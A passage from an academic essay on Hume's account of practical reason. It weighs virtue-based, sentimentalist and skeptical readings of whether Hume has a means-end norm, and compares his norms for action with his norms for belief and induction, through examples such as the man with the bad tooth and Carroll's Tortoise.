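The virtue reading starts from passages like these. Kieran Setiya defended it in *Hume on Practical Reason* (2004), writing in a sentence Persu quotes that "for Hume, the standards of practical reason are the standards of ethical virtue". Setiya uses "practical inference" for the process by which passions give rise to other passions and to actions, which includes more than the step from ends to means. Love leads to benevolence, for instance, and Hume attributes this to the original constitution of the mind, not to a further desire. Such a transition doesn't discover a truth, so Hume doesn't call it reasoning. But people can have good or bad dispositions to make these transitions, and on Setiya's reading the good ones are the virtuous ones.

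Mason recommends a similar approach, which she calls virtue-theoretic Humeanism. It begins with the kind of character we have reason to admire. Its rival begins with a model of how desires and beliefs produce actions, and derives from it a standard of efficiency that applies whatever the person's ends are. Virtue-theoretic Humeans can still criticize people who are too lazy or inefficient to take the means to their ends, but they treat this as only one practical defect among others, such as imprudence and injustice.

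On this reading, Hume can fault the man who has a bad tooth and stays at home without finding any error in his reasoning. Someone who considers the man from the general point of view foresees his pain, feels some of it by sympathy, and disapproves of whatever in him will cause it.

It is harder to say which virtue he lacks. If prudence is the ability to see what one's interest requires, he has it. Strength of mind looks more promising, since Hume says in the second *Enquiry* that everyone wants happiness but few succeed in getting it, and that one considerable cause is a lack of the strength of mind to resist present ease or pleasure. This fits the man who sacrifices his tooth to spend an afternoon among his roses. But strength of mind consists in the calm passions prevailing over the violent ones, and the man in the original example has no opposing passion to overcome. Irresolution comes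 closer to describing his fault, although Hume would probably suspect an irresolute man of being fond of his ease.

On the virtue reading, the fault doesn't need a name, because Hume defines a vice as any mental quality that a spectator would disapprove of once he understood it. A man whose desire for an end regularly failed to produce a desire for the means would do himself a great deal of harm, and a spectator who understood this would disapprove of the quality.

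The word "regularly" is important here because Hume judges lasting qualities. Suppose the man is usually energetic, but on this one morning he inexplicably does nothing. Hume, like any spectator who knew him, would call this out of character and find little to blame. By the instrumental norm, though, the man is as incoherent as a habitual idler who wants his tooth saved and stays at home. So the virtue reading lets Hume criticize the idler but gives him much less basis for criticizing the single lapse.

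Hampton objected that this is the wrong kind of criticism. Persu quotes her as saying that "calling someone imprudent is not calling her mistaken", and she thinks the idea of a mistake is central to a charge of irrationality. Hume gives her some support, because he counts good sense and a quick wit among the qualities we approve of, and nobody makes a mistake by being born without them. Her objection would succeed against anyone who offered the virtue reading as proof that Hume found people who ignore the means irrational, but it doesn't show that he found no fault in them.

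### Reasoning from a feeling

A spectator can use Hume's standard to judge someone else. If it is to guide conduct, people must also be able to apply it to themselves before they act. Radcliffe's example of the woman who might boast to her friend shows how they can do this without Kant's hypothetical imperatives, which Radcliffe regards as only one form of instrumentalism. Mason sets out the woman's reasoning in three steps:

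1. Cruelty is vicious, or in other words, I ought to avoid being cruel. (This comes from a feeling of moral displeasure.)
2. In this case, to avoid cruelty I must not talk about my success in front of my friend. (This comes from reason.)
3. So I ought not to talk about my success in front of my friend. (This comes from feeling and reason together.)

The woman reaches the first step by considering cruelty from the general point of view. It displeases her, and the displeasure causes her to believe that cruelty is vicious. Radcliffe finds the point clearer with a vice than with a virtue, because approving of a quality might lead me to think only that I may act in a certain way, while disapproval leads me to think that I ought not to. Mason thinks getting from "cruelty is vicious" to "I ought to avoid it" still needs a defense. She finds one in Hume's account of the general point of view, which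 corrects the biases of sympathy and gives us an ideal of character that can motivate us.

The second step is ordinary reasoning about causes. The woman has evidence that talk of her success makes her friend jealous. A cruel person could draw the same inference and look forward to the visit.

Mason argues that the third step doesn't depend on a principle of reason that makes kindness the woman's end, because the first step already contains an "ought". This is right, but the woman must still get from what she ought to avoid to what she ought to do to avoid it. Hume could explain this in two ways. Boasting to this friend may simply be a case of cruelty, so calling it vicious applies a general judgment to an instance. Or her displeasure at cruelty may spread to the boasting that would cause her friend's pain, as Hume says passions generally do. Neither explanation requires a rule of reason governing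 the will.

If the woman reaches the conclusion and boasts anyway, her fault is that she isn't disposed to respond to that conclusion. A thoroughly kind person might not have needed to reason, because she would have seen at once that boasting would hurt. Someone less kind may still have a sense of duty. Hume describes a man who feels no gratitude, dislikes himself for it, and performs grateful actions in the hope of acquiring the feeling, or at least of hiding from himself that he lacks it.

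The man with the bad tooth could reason in the same way. He may feel that neglecting one's health is a vice, see that staying at home would be neglect, and conclude that he ought to go. If his desire to keep the tooth doesn't move him to go, shame at his negligence might. Radcliffe thinks that insisting prudence must be a requirement of rationality and not of morality begs the question against Hume, and her account shows how a person can hold himself to a standard of prudence that he recognizes by feeling. But if the man felt the shame and still didn't go, Hume could only find a further fault in his character.

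The example also shows the limits of calling this theory instrumentalist. Suppose the woman wants to wound her friend and knows that boasting is the only way to do it. No moral feeling leads her to think she ought to boast. Radcliffe's pattern therefore yields an "ought" about means when the person already accepts an "ought" about the end. An instrumental norm would still require the malicious woman either to boast or to give up her plan.

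### Kong's articulating reason

Kong agrees with Radcliffe that skeptical readers import Kant's idea of practical reason into Hume, but she thinks that if we read Hume without that idea, he isn't an instrumentalist. In her view, Hume doesn't assume that practical reason has to justify moral claims to a detached observer, or that it must do so by a formal procedure that relies on no view of which ends are good. On her reading, people use practical reason to put into words the values they already share, and to help them judge one another's characters and their own.

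Kong's best evidence is a passage at the start of the second *Enquiry*. Hume says that the final verdict on a character probably depends on a feeling that nature has made universal in humans. But he adds that "much reasoning should precede" this feeling, since we often have to establish facts, draw distinctions and make comparisons before we can feel the right thing. He thinks moral beauty is like beauty in the arts, where argument can correct a false taste. Kong also gives sympathy a role in deliberation. She says that because we feel other people's opinions of us, we ask how an end reflects on our character as well as how to reach it. On this view, a person who goes wrong practically might be one whose antisocial behavior cuts her off from others.

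Kong is right about how much reasoning goes into Hume's moral judgments. But in the passage from the *Enquiry*, this reasoning consists in finding and comparing facts to prepare for a feeling. It can go wrong through a mistaken fact or comparison, as reasoning about the weather can. By Mason's criterion, practical reasoning must be open to a specifically practical defect, and here such a defect would lie in the person's feelings or in how she responds to them. Kong can call the whole process practical reason, since Hume's narrow definition doesn't bind anyone else, but she is then applying the term to something he divided between reason and sentiment.

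Kong's reading also has little to do with means. The man with the bad tooth may be excellent company and share all his neighbors' values. On her reading, Hume could tell him how his idleness looks to them and why they value people who look after themselves. This might well persuade him to get the tooth treated, but it isn't a requirement that he either get it treated or stop intending to save it.

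### Whose feelings count?

David Phillips, whose 2005 article is also called *Hume on Practical Reason*, sides with Kong and Radcliffe. He calls the skeptical reading "nihilist". According to Kong, he objects that it relies on assumptions about authoritative norms of reason that are foreign to Hume. The skeptic finds no norms of that kind in Hume and concludes that he has no norms for action. Millgram, for instance, concludes that for Hume there is no practical reasoning at all. Phillips answers that this doesn't follow from what Hume says about passions. He grants that passions can't be true or false, but says this "does not entail that they cannot be correct or incorrect", a passage that Dorsey (2008) quotes with approval in *Hume's Internalism Reconsidered*.

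Phillips's point about entailment is sound, but it only leaves room for norms. Dorsey tries to say what they are. His main target is a view that many people attribute to Hume, that a person has a reason to do something only if it promotes what that person ultimately desires. This view, which Dorsey calls normative internalism, is much stronger than Korsgaard's internalism requirement, which says only that reasons must be able to move a rational person. If Hume accepted normative internalism, he could criticize a desire only by pointing to a false belief or to the person's other desires.

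Dorsey finds no good evidence that Hume accepted it. He agrees with Phillips about the *Treatise*, and compares two drinkers who prefer different beers. Neither has made a factual error, but one of them may still have bad taste. In the second *Enquiry*, a man is asked why he exercises, and Dorsey thinks he is being asked to explain his desires, not to justify them. Even if the man were being asked for a justification, Hume concludes that something must be desirable because it agrees with "human sentiment and affection", not that it must agree with the sentiments of the person asking.

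Dorsey's positive case relies on Hume's essay *Of the Standard of Taste*. Hume says there that anyone who ranks the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton is as wrong as someone who thinks a molehill as high as Tenerife, although a preference for Ogilby is only a feeling. The standard is the joint verdict of good critics, who have strong sense and delicate feelings, have had practice, have compared many works, and are free of prejudice. Dorsey extends it to desires in steps:

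1. Hume judges aesthetic feelings by an independent standard.
2. He thinks that moral feelings work in the same way as aesthetic ones.
3. So he judges moral feelings by an independent standard.
4. He doesn't distinguish the feelings with which we assess characters from the feelings that move us to act.
5. So he judges the feelings that move us by an independent standard.

The fourth step is doubtful. Dorsey relies on a paragraph in which Hume says that taste gives us our sense of beauty and virtue and also "becomes a motive to action". This shows that taste can move people, but not that every desire is an exercise of taste, which we could test as we test a critic's opinion of a poem. Hume can reach the conclusion more directly. He holds that when we praise an action, we are really praising the motive behind it. We therefore judge motives from the general point of view, whatever their relation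 to taste.

Dorsey also has to show that a person whose desires fail the standard has a reason to change them or to act differently. He cites Hume's statement in the second *Enquiry* that moral inquiry aims to teach us our duty and to form the right habits in us. Hume makes this statement while presenting the case for basing morality on sentiment, and Hume goes on to accept much of that case. Dorsey says it would be perverse to recommend these habits to people who had no reason to acquire them. He adds that the standard is more than majority opinion, because Hume finds it in human nature and regards departures from it as defects.

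This makes it likely that Hume thought his readers had reason to be virtuous. It is weaker evidence that he thought the same of someone who doesn't share the feelings on which the standard depends. Hume could call such a person defective, as he would call a person color-blind, without supposing that the defect gives the person a reason to do anything. Dorsey would reply that we have reason to remedy defects in our nature, but Hume doesn't say so in the passages Dorsey cites.

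If Dorsey is right, Hume's standard is further from an instrumental norm than it first seemed. The man with the bad tooth might have reason to see a dentist even if he didn't care about his teeth, because a good judge would want him to look after himself. And wanting a vicious end would not give someone a reason to take the means to it.

### Two poisoners

The instrumental norm applies to every end that a person intends to reach, good or bad. To test whether Hume's approval of useful qualities extends as far, suppose two nephews each intend to poison an uncle on Friday for his money. Each knows he must buy arsenic by then. Neither has any scruples, fear of being caught or other competing desire. The competent nephew buys the arsenic, while the incompetent one stays at home until the shop has closed, still intending to poison his uncle on Friday. Only the incompetent nephew breaks the norm.

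From the general point of view, both nephews are vicious because they are malicious. Hume doesn't think the competent one's efficiency redeems him, though a spectator might admire it in the abstract. In the third book of the *Treatise* he says that courage and ambition without benevolence "are fit only to make a tyrant and public robber", and that the same is true of judgment and capacity. These qualities help or harm society depending on the passions that direct them. The incompetent nephew's idleness has saved his uncle's life, and anyone who sympathizes with the uncle will be glad of it.

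A defender of the virtue reading can reply that Hume judges a quality by its usual effects. Hume says that "virtue in rags is still virtue", and that we still admire a man whose good qualities can't help anyone because he is in a dungeon. He explains that something well suited to an agreeable end pleases us even when circumstances prevent it from working. Irresolution could displease us in the same way, even when it happens to do good. The habit that saved the uncle will make the nephew lose his teeth and his livelihood, so Hume can call him irresolute and mean it as a criticism.

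This criticism applies to a nephew who is idle about everything, but only because of what his idleness does in the rest of his life. It gives us no reason to fault him for not buying arsenic. To isolate that failure, we can imagine another nephew who is prompt and capable in all his lawful business but never takes the first step toward any crime he intends. A spectator would disapprove of his intentions but would have no reason to disapprove of this disposition, which protects his neighbors and keeps him out of prison. Yet each time the nephew intends a murder and neglects the necessary means, he breaks the instrumental norm just as the man with the bad tooth does.

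The two standards can conflict even when the end isn't wicked. Suppose a man has chosen his own ruin to spare a stranger some slight uneasiness, as in Hume's example. He needs only to sign away his estate, but he never does. His failure is useful to him and does the stranger almost no harm.

The best remaining option for the virtue reading is that incoherence is disagreeable to contemplate, whatever it leads to. Hume allows that some qualities please or displease us immediately, apart from their usefulness. A spectator might share Clarke's view that people who ignore the means to their ends are ridiculous, whatever those ends are. But Hume says irresolution is vicious merely because of the ruin it brings. He would need a separate argument to show that people disapprove of failing to take the means when the failure is harmless or beneficial.

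Setiya would not regard this result as an objection. Persu quotes him as calling Hume's position "a radical anti-instrumentalism", and as holding that we can't evaluate a practical inference without regard to what it is about. On this reading, a person who lacks the virtues falls short of Hume's standard however efficiently he acts. The poisoners show why Setiya's description of Hume is better than Radcliffe's. Under Hume's standard, efficient murder is a fault and neglecting the means sometimes isn't, so the standard is not just a renamed instrumental norm.

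### What the skeptic can concede

A skeptic can accept nearly all of this. Hume has a standard for conduct, people can fall short of it while knowing all the relevant facts, and most people who habitually neglect the means to their ends do fall short of it. The skeptic denies only that these people are irrational. Radcliffe and Mason don't claim that they are, and on Setiya's reading, Hume avoids the word "reason" for the standard.

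Korsgaard foresaw this defense of Hume. In a passage that Mason quotes, she argues that if Hume bases the requirement to take the means on virtue, then "virtue" plays the same role for him as "reason" does for his opponents, and they disagree only about a word. She adds that he would have to grant her main point, that there can be no norm about means without norms about ends.

Mason has a good answer to the charge that the dispute is verbal. Hume makes feeling essential to the standard, whereas Clarke and Wollaston thought reason could discern right and wrong without feeling. The two sides also disagree about whom the standard binds. Clarke's relations of fitness hold for any being that can understand them. Mason accepts that a Humean standard won't have authority over all rational agents as such, and hopes to show only that it has authority over human beings, who can sympathize as well as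 reason.

Korsgaard's other point is harder to reject. Hume approves of industry and resolution for the sake of the good they usually do, so his approval of taking the means depends on his approval of what the means lead to. But this gives him a case against idleness, not the instrumental norm that she thought he might rescue. The case against idleness applies to many of the people who violate that norm, but not to the energetic man who lapses once or the nephew who is idle only about crime. It also applies to some people who satisfy the norm, such as the man who prefers his roses to his tooth and acts accordingly.

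The man with the bad tooth may say that he doesn't care what anyone thinks of his character. A Kantian would take this to show that the virtue reading gives him no real requirement, since he can dismiss it. Mason replies that vices typically dispose people to dismiss the considerations that matter to the virtuous. So his indifference may be part of the fault his friends see in him.

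## Does Hume leave reasoning about facts any better off than reasoning about action?

The man with the bad tooth believes that a dentist can save it. On the skeptical reading, reason can criticize that belief but not his staying at home. Yet Hume explains the belief, like desires and actions, by its causes. Korsgaard's argument from causal necessity assumes that such an explanation rules out a norm of action. If it also rules out a norm of belief, the argument proves more than most skeptical readers want.

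### Inference by custom

In the *Treatise* (1.3.6), Hume asks what takes people from something they observe to a cause or effect that they don't observe. If reason did this, he argues, it would have to rely on the principle that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Demonstration can't establish the principle, because we can conceive of nature changing its course. Reasoning from experience can't establish it either, because all such reasoning takes it for granted. Hume concludes that we make the inference through custom, the mind's tendency to repeat a transition it has often made. His account has four steps:

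1. A woman has often seen lightning and then heard thunder.
2. She sees lightning again.
3. Custom carries her mind from the lightning to the idea of thunder.
4. The idea takes on some of the liveliness of what she has just seen, and this lively idea is her belief that thunder is coming.

She does not judge at any step that past storms give her a reason to expect thunder. She may feel that thunder must follow, and at 1.3.14 Hume traces the idea of necessity to this feeling. In the last section of Book 1, *Conclusion of this book*, he describes the tie between cause and effect as "nothing but that determination of the mind, which is acquir'd by custom".

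Norman Kemp Smith wrote in 1905 that Hume's view of reason as the slave of the passions "has its exact counterpart in his theory of knowledge" (quoted in Millican 2025, *Hume, Naturalism and Scepticism*). He meant that natural instinct governs belief as passion governs conduct, and that reason can't justify either.

### A dilemma about causes and norms

If a causal explanation of what someone does or thinks excluded any norm for it, Hume would have no norm for belief, since he holds that custom causes our beliefs about matters of fact. Someone who trusts oil of cloves against all his experience would be no more open to criticism than the man who stays at home. Hume also couldn't say, as he does, that when a passion rests on a false judgment, it is the judgment that is unreasonable.

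If a causal explanation doesn't exclude a norm, a person who forms a belief through custom can still form it well or badly. But then the fact that desires and beliefs cause actions can't show that there is no norm for action. Hume might still reject such a norm, but he would need another reason.

Korsgaard could accept the first alternative and say that Hume's thinkers don't really draw conclusions any more than his agents really act on reasons. This would be consistent, but would make Hume a skeptic about reason in general, and his remarks about action would lose their special interest. Millgram can avoid the dilemma because the representation argument relies on what passions are, not on how they arise.

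Hume's own practice favors the second alternative. Immediately after his account of necessity he gives rules for judging causes and effects, and Millican observes that nothing in Hume's discussion of them is skeptical. In the first *Enquiry*, Hume writes that a wise man "proportions his belief to the evidence". Schmidt's *Hume and the Unity of Reasons* illustrates this with Iyad, who is about to press a light switch. The more uniformly the lamp has lit when he pressed the switch before, the more confident he should be that it will light now. A wise man and a credulous one both form expectations through custom, but only the wise man's confidence matches how uniform his past experience has been.

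Custom also produces beliefs that Hume condemns. At 1.3.13, he attributes national prejudice to hasty general rules, which make people think an Irishman can't be witty even while they enjoy his conversation. At 1.4.4, he compares two people in the dark. One hears a voice and concludes that somebody is near, and Hume says he reasons "justly and naturally". The other is afraid of ghosts without knowing why. Hume allows that he too may reason naturally, but only in the sense that a disease is natural. So Hume thinks an inference can have natural causes and still be a bad one.

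These texts remove an argument against a norm of action, but they do not state such a norm. Hume lists rules for judging causes, yet he never gives a rule that a person who has judged correctly must take the means to their end.

### When the rules for belief undermine belief

Hume's most destructive argument about reason, at 1.4.1, starts from the norm that we "ought always to correct" our first judgment about a thing by a second judgment about our own understanding, since we have made mistakes before. Someone who adds up a long column of figures should therefore be less than certain of the total. But his estimate of his own reliability is also a judgment, so he should correct it too, and then correct that correction, and so on. Hume thinks each correction weakens the original belief until nothing remains of it.

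Suppose that each round of reflection multiplied the person's confidence by 0.9. If he began fully confident, his confidence would fall to 0.81 after two rounds and to about 0.35 after ten, and would keep approaching zero. The assumption is doubtful, because someone who questions an estimate of his own reliability may find that it was too low. Hume needs a reason to think that reflection always lowers confidence, and he doesn't give a convincing one.

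Hume thinks people still go on believing because the later corrections are too strained and remote to affect them, not because they have refuted the argument. He infers that belief belongs more to the feeling side of our nature than to the thinking side. If he is right, a person who corrected his judgments as reason requires would end up with no beliefs, and people keep theirs because they don't fully comply. So there can be a norm of reason that we don't have to follow all the way.

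In the *Conclusion*, Hume tries to decide what to do about this. If people accepted every suggestion of the imagination, they would believe absurdities. If they relied only on the understanding, the understanding would destroy itself. A rule against all elaborate reasoning would put an end to science, and the rule would itself need elaborate reasoning to support it. "I know not what ought to be done in the present case", he writes, and adds that he can only observe what people commonly do. He clearly separates the question of whether people should go on believing from the question of how they do so, which he answers by observing that they forget these difficulties.

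### What kind of "ought" is at 1.4.7.11?

Dinner, conversation and backgammon relieve Hume's despair for the moment, and he then considers when to listen to reason. He writes that when reason is lively and "mixes itself with some propensity, it ought to be assented to". Otherwise, it "never can have any title to operate upon us". The Hume scholar Don Garrett called this the Title Principle.

Hume's wording counts against reading the "ought" as a prediction, as in Korsgaard's example of the person who ought to be home by now. The prediction would be plausible, since people do assent to lively reasoning that suits their inclinations. But "title" means a right to influence us, not the power to do so, and a few lines earlier Hume says that we ought to preserve our skepticism in all the incidents of life, which people plainly fail to do.

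Hume's theory of belief raises another difficulty for reading the principle as a norm. If a belief is a lively idea, then anyone whose reasoning has given her a lively idea of its conclusion already believes it. It seems that nobody could break the first half of the principle, yet people must be able to break a norm. The best answer is that people have some control over what they think about. A person can go on rehearsing skeptical arguments until her ordinary convictions weaken, as Hume had just done, or she can close the book. She could then break the principle by struggling against the convictions that return when she closes it.

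The "ought" doesn't seem to come from truth. Hume has just said of even his most exact reasoning that "I can give no reason why I shou'd assent to it", and that it leaves him with a strong propensity to see things in a certain way. So Schmidt contrasts the Title Principle, which lets us follow our inclinations in forming beliefs, with the argument she finds in the first *Enquiry* that our ways of reasoning tend to lead to truth.

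Hume's case for reasoning is practical. He says he would be "a loser in point of pleasure" if he gave up philosophy. He is curious, and he hopes to instruct mankind and make a name for himself. He also thinks people can hardly avoid speculating beyond daily life, so they should choose the guide that is "safest and most agreeable". He recommends philosophy over superstition because philosophical errors are usually harmless. The "ought" at 1.4.7.11 therefore probably has the same source as Hume's approval of useful and agreeable qualities of character. He uses it to recommend a way of managing one's mind that a sensible person would approve of.

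If so, the principle makes the authority of reasoning over belief depend partly on inclination. This narrows a contrast that Mason describes. She notes that two people who want different things may have reasons to do different things. Someone in a hurry to finish a scarf, for example, has reason to choose a thicker yarn. But differences in what people want don't give them reason to believe different propositions on the same evidence. She warns that this sort of difference tends to make practical reason look deficient to anyone who measures it against theoretical reason. In the *Conclusion*, though, Hume doesn't treat theoretical reason as the secure standard that this comparison assumes. The principle's "ought" doesn't apply to someone with no inclination to pursue a refined argument, even if the argument has no flaw.

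The principle still doesn't require the man with the bad tooth to go to the dentist. His reasoning about dentists is lively and connects with his desire to keep the tooth, so he ought to believe its conclusion, which he already does.

### Do practical grounds for belief need practical reason?

Nathan Sasser holds that Hume's answer to skepticism is purely practical. On his reading, the skeptical arguments leave our beliefs without any justification that bears on their truth, and Hume keeps these beliefs because life goes better with them. This fits the remarks about pleasure and safety in the *Conclusion*, but it is awkward for anyone who also thinks that Hume recognizes no practical reasons. If nothing can be a reason to do or want anything, a belief's usefulness isn't a reason to keep it. Hume's last defense of reasoning about facts would then rest on a kind of consideration that his arguments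 about action exclude.

Hume's language in the *Conclusion* makes this more than a problem for Sasser. He asks what obligation he is under to waste his time on philosophy, and "to what end can it serve", whether for mankind or for his own interest. He says that when he does resist his inclinations, he will have "a good reason" for it. He seems here to treat a pursuit that serves no end as one he has no reason to continue. He admits his mood is splenetic, but he goes on using the same type of consideration once it improves.

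Millican finds a related argument in the last section of the first *Enquiry*. Hume's main objection to the skeptics there is that no lasting good could come of their success, since "all human life must perish" if everyone adopted their principles. This would be a good objection even if people could live by skeptical beliefs. Millican rejects Kemp Smith and Peter Strawson's view that Hume answered the skeptic by pointing out that nature makes us believe. Hume does write that "Nature is always too strong for principle", but only to explain why we needn't fear that skeptics will succeed.

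On Millican's reading, Hume begins by trusting our faculties when we use them carefully. He doesn't demand proof that they are reliable, because any proof would have to use them, but he will stop relying on a faculty if experience shows that it misleads us. Our inability to justify induction doesn't show that induction misleads us. The skeptic also can't promise that giving up induction will benefit us, because a promise about the future would itself rely on induction.

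Hume's treatment of the external world supports Millican's claim that a belief isn't justified just because nature makes us hold it. In the *Treatise*, Hume says that almost everyone takes their own perceptions to be objects that continue to exist unperceived. He thinks this belief is false but nearly irresistible. The same point applies to action. If people can't help holding a false belief, the fact that they generally take the means to their ends doesn't show that they ought to.

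The argument from the death of mankind doesn't need the instrumental norm, though it looks instrumental because it recommends induction as necessary for something people want. A skeptic could satisfy that norm by ceasing to intend to stay alive, and Hume obviously doesn't mean to offer him this way out. He means that the skeptic's principles would do terrible harm, and he expects his readers to care. A defender of Sasser can therefore say that practical grounds for belief have whatever authority Hume gives to the useful and the agreeable, and that this authority comes from feeling, not from reason in the strict sense. This removes the inconsistency only if the defender gives up the claim that nobody has a reason to do anything. The defender can still hold the narrower claim that no action is contrary to reason in the strict sense.

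### Describing reason and endorsing it

The dispute about induction has largely been about what Hume means by "reason". *Hume on Induction and the Faculties* traces the recent stages of the debate, in which Harold Noonan developed Garrett's interpretation, Kenneth Winkler insisted on a normative one, and Millican objected to the view that "reason" is just a descriptive name for our ability to infer. On the descriptive view, when Hume denies that reason produces causal inference, he means that no argument leads us to make such inferences, not that they are unjustified.

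David Owen also takes Hume to be explaining how we reason. He contrasts Hume with early modern theories that explained inference by a faculty of reason and treated a description of the mind as also a standard for it. In Owen's view, Hume keeps much of this vocabulary but does not treat reason as a faculty that works independently of others, such as the imagination.

If these readings are right, they should affect how we read Hume on action. Saying that an inference or an action doesn't come from reason would describe its origin, without implying that the inference or action is bad. Garrett (2007), in *Reasons to act and believe*, concludes that Hume can properly regard many beliefs and actions as "rationally justified" in several senses. He notes that Hume often uses "reasonable" more broadly than in the Book 3 passage where he says that actions are never reasonable or unreasonable. Garrett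 thinks the context of that passage shows that Hume means only conformity with the faculty of inference.

Garrett also argues for a less sceptical reading of the *Conclusion*. Hume says there that the understanding, acting alone, leaves "not the lowest degree of evidence" in any proposition. Garrett points out that in the *Treatise* "evidence" means evidentness, or degree of assurance, so Hume is reporting a loss of conviction, not a lack of justification. This is convincing for that sentence, but less so for Hume's statement that he can give no reason why he should assent to his own best reasoning. That statement is hard to read as a report of how confident he feels.

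A skeptical reader can accept most of what Garrett says. Under the instrumental norm, a person who intends an end but neglects the means is irrational for combining the two. None of the broader uses of "reasonable" that Garrett cites establishes this, even if they show that some actions are justified in some sense of "rational".

Karl Schafer subtitled his 2016 chapter on Hume and practical reason *Against the Normative Authority of Reason*. The subtitle describes a position that fits the *Conclusion* better than skepticism about practical reason alone does. On this position, reason has no authority over us merely because it is reason, whether we are deciding what to do or what to believe, but we may still endorse good reasoning for what it does. In the 3:16am interview *Having cake and eating it with Hume and Spinoza*, Garrett mentions that Hume lists many causes that make some people reason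 better than others. To say that some people reason better is to evaluate them, and Hume can explain that evaluation by our approval of good sense.

Annette Baier and Owen both look to Hume's moral theory for support of this kind. The support is somewhat circular, because we have to reason about the effects of good sense before we can approve of it. This would be a serious objection if Hume were trying to prove to a skeptic that reason is reliable, but it is less serious if, as Millican thinks, he starts by trusting our faculties and then checks whether anything counts against them.

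### Truth and the requirement to reason well

The skeptic about practical reason can better answer the charge of proving too much by saying that beliefs can be false, whereas Hume thinks passions can't be. Millgram relies on this difference when he allows rational criticism of judgments but not of the desires they prompt. This reply doesn't depend on any claim about causes, because even if custom produces beliefs and passion produces actions, only beliefs can be judged correct or incorrect by the facts.

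Beliefs, unlike actions, can be true or false. This difference is enough to explain why Hume lists mistakes about objects and mistakes about means but doesn't list neglect of the means as a third error. It isn't enough to give him a norm of reasoning. Suppose one man tosses a coin to decide whether a dentist can save his tooth, and the toss gives him a true belief. Another man forms the same belief about his own tooth after studying the dentist's long record of success, but his tooth turns out to be the exception. If truth is the only standard, the first man has done well and the second badly. A norm of good reasoning would have to reverse this verdict. The fact that beliefs can be true or false doesn't reverse it, because the falsity of a belief doesn't by itself require anyone to revise it.

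Schmidt offers a way to connect truth with good reasoning. In the first *Enquiry*, Hume finds "a kind of pre-established harmony" between the course of nature and the order of our ideas, which she takes to mean that inference from experience tends to produce true beliefs. Following Hsueh Qu, she suggests that we may begin by trusting our faculties, use them to investigate themselves, and find them reliable. This explains why the careful man's method is better than the coin, even though it failed him once.

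It still doesn't explain why anyone is required to use the better method. The obvious explanation is that believers aim at truth and careful reasoning is the means to it. But then the requirement to reason well is a case of the instrumental norm. So a skeptic who says that Hume has no instrumental norm can't use this explanation to show that theoretical reason has an authority practical reason lacks.

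The skeptic might answer that truth isn't an optional end, because believing something involves aiming at truth. Hume's account of belief gives this little support, since he takes a belief to be a lively idea, which need not aim at anything. At the end of Book 2, he treats the love of truth as a passion that needs explaining, and traces it mainly to the pleasure of exercising our minds. In the *Conclusion*, he also says that reasoning from causes and effects leads to beliefs that contradict our belief that matter continues to exist when nobody perceives it, though both ways of thinking are natural. At least one of these beliefs must be false. He asks how people who accept both can call themselves philosophers, but he doesn't find a rule of reason for deciding which to give up.

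Michael Smith suggests one source of Hume's doubts about reasoning, both about facts and about action. In deduction, the steps from one belief to another match the steps from premises to conclusion. Smith thinks this match led Hume to explain the rationality of the mental steps by the validity of the argument. Inference from experience has no valid argument behind it, and Hume supposed that the step from an end to the means has none either. Smith himself denies that rationality needs this sort of backing. His diagnosis doesn't explain Hume's argument at 1.4.1, which extends to demonstration, but it fits the argument about induction, where Hume looks for a supporting argument and doesn't find one.

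If Smith is right, someone who thinks Hume's arguments imply that the man at home is not irrational should say the same of a man who sees lightning and, despite his experience of storms, fails to expect thunder. Hume would find both men extraordinary. He could add only that the second man will be wrong if he expects silence, and if the man expects nothing, he won't even have a false belief.

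## Can Hume's followers justify a means-end norm, or do without one?

Later Humeans hold that a person's reasons for action come from that person's desires, and most add that someone who ignores the means to his ends, like the man who stays at home with a bad tooth, is irrational. These two claims are hard to combine. If the means-end norm's authority comes from a desire, the norm doesn't bind people who lack that desire. If it comes from no desire, as Hampton argued, then reason requires at least one thing of people whatever they want. According to Finlay, rationalists argue that a Humean who accepts one such requirement has no principled ground for ruling out others, such as Kant's categorical imperative.

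### Dreier and the Tortoise

In a 1997 paper on Humean doubts about justifying morality, James Dreier accepts the exception and tries to show that it is the only one. He states the norm as a means-ends rule: if you desire something and believe that an action will get it for you, you ought to do it. He thinks this rule has a special status because, in words that Mason quotes, it is "the sine qua non of having reasons at all".

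His argument adapts a dialogue that Lewis Carroll published in 1895. Achilles offers the Tortoise two premises, that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. The Tortoise accepts both but does not conclude that the two sides are equal to each other. So Achilles asks him to accept that if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise agrees, treats this as a third premise, and still doesn't draw the conclusion. Achilles now needs a fourth premise to connect the first three to the conclusion, then a fifth. The usual moral is that a rule of inference can't function as just another premise. At some point a thinker has to draw the conclusion, and accepting another statement is not the same as doing that.

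In Dreier's version, desires take the place of premises. Suppose a friend of the man with the bad tooth thinks the man lacks a desire to take the means to his ends, and somehow gives him one. The man now wants to save his tooth and to take the means to his ends, and he knows that visiting the dentist would satisfy both desires. But his trouble was that he could want something, know how to get it, and still do nothing, so he can fail to act on the new desire too. The same is true of any further desire. So his problem isn't a missing desire, and the norm can't get its authority from one.

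On a Humean view, giving him ordinary reasons won't help either. His friend might point out that toothache will spoil his holiday, but that bears on what he should do only if he ought to take the means to a pleasant holiday. Without the rule, nothing could count as a reason for him to do anything. Dreier concludes that a Humean can fairly ask what reason people have to be moral without having to answer the same question about the means-ends rule, because anyone who asks for a reason already relies on that rule.

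The regress is a good argument against basing the means-end norm on a desire, but it applies to other norms too. Suppose a woman believes that people ought to keep their promises, knows that she promised to visit her aunt, and stays at home. Accepting a further principle, that people ought to do what their principles require, would not get her to go, just as accepting a third premise did not get the Tortoise to accept the conclusion. The same problem arises for every rule that leads from thought to action, so Dreier can set the means-end rule apart only by relying on his claim that it is indispensable to having reasons.

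That claim is plausible only if all reasons depend on desires. Raz, in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, assumes instead that the value of worthwhile things, such as canoeing down the Colorado River, gives everyone a reason to engage with them and respect them. If he is right, a person could have reasons without the means-ends rule. Even a Humean might doubt the claim, because a man who hums for enjoyment seems to have a reason to hum, though he isn't taking a means to anything further.

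Needing the rule in general also doesn't mean having to follow it every time. Someone who never responded to means might be incapable of having reasons, but the man with the bad tooth may look after himself well on other mornings. Finlay raises a similar objection to Korsgaard, who argues in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) that if a person always let dread or dullness stop him, he would never will anything and would not exist as an agent apart from his impulses. Finlay answers that a person could then reasonably ignore the norm on many occasions, as one can sometimes skip brushing one's teeth. He also asks why anyone must avoid this kind of nonexistence, since Buddhists, for example, regard the self as a myth. If Korsgaard replied that people want to exist as agents, she would be basing the norm on a desire after all.

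### What else do agents need?

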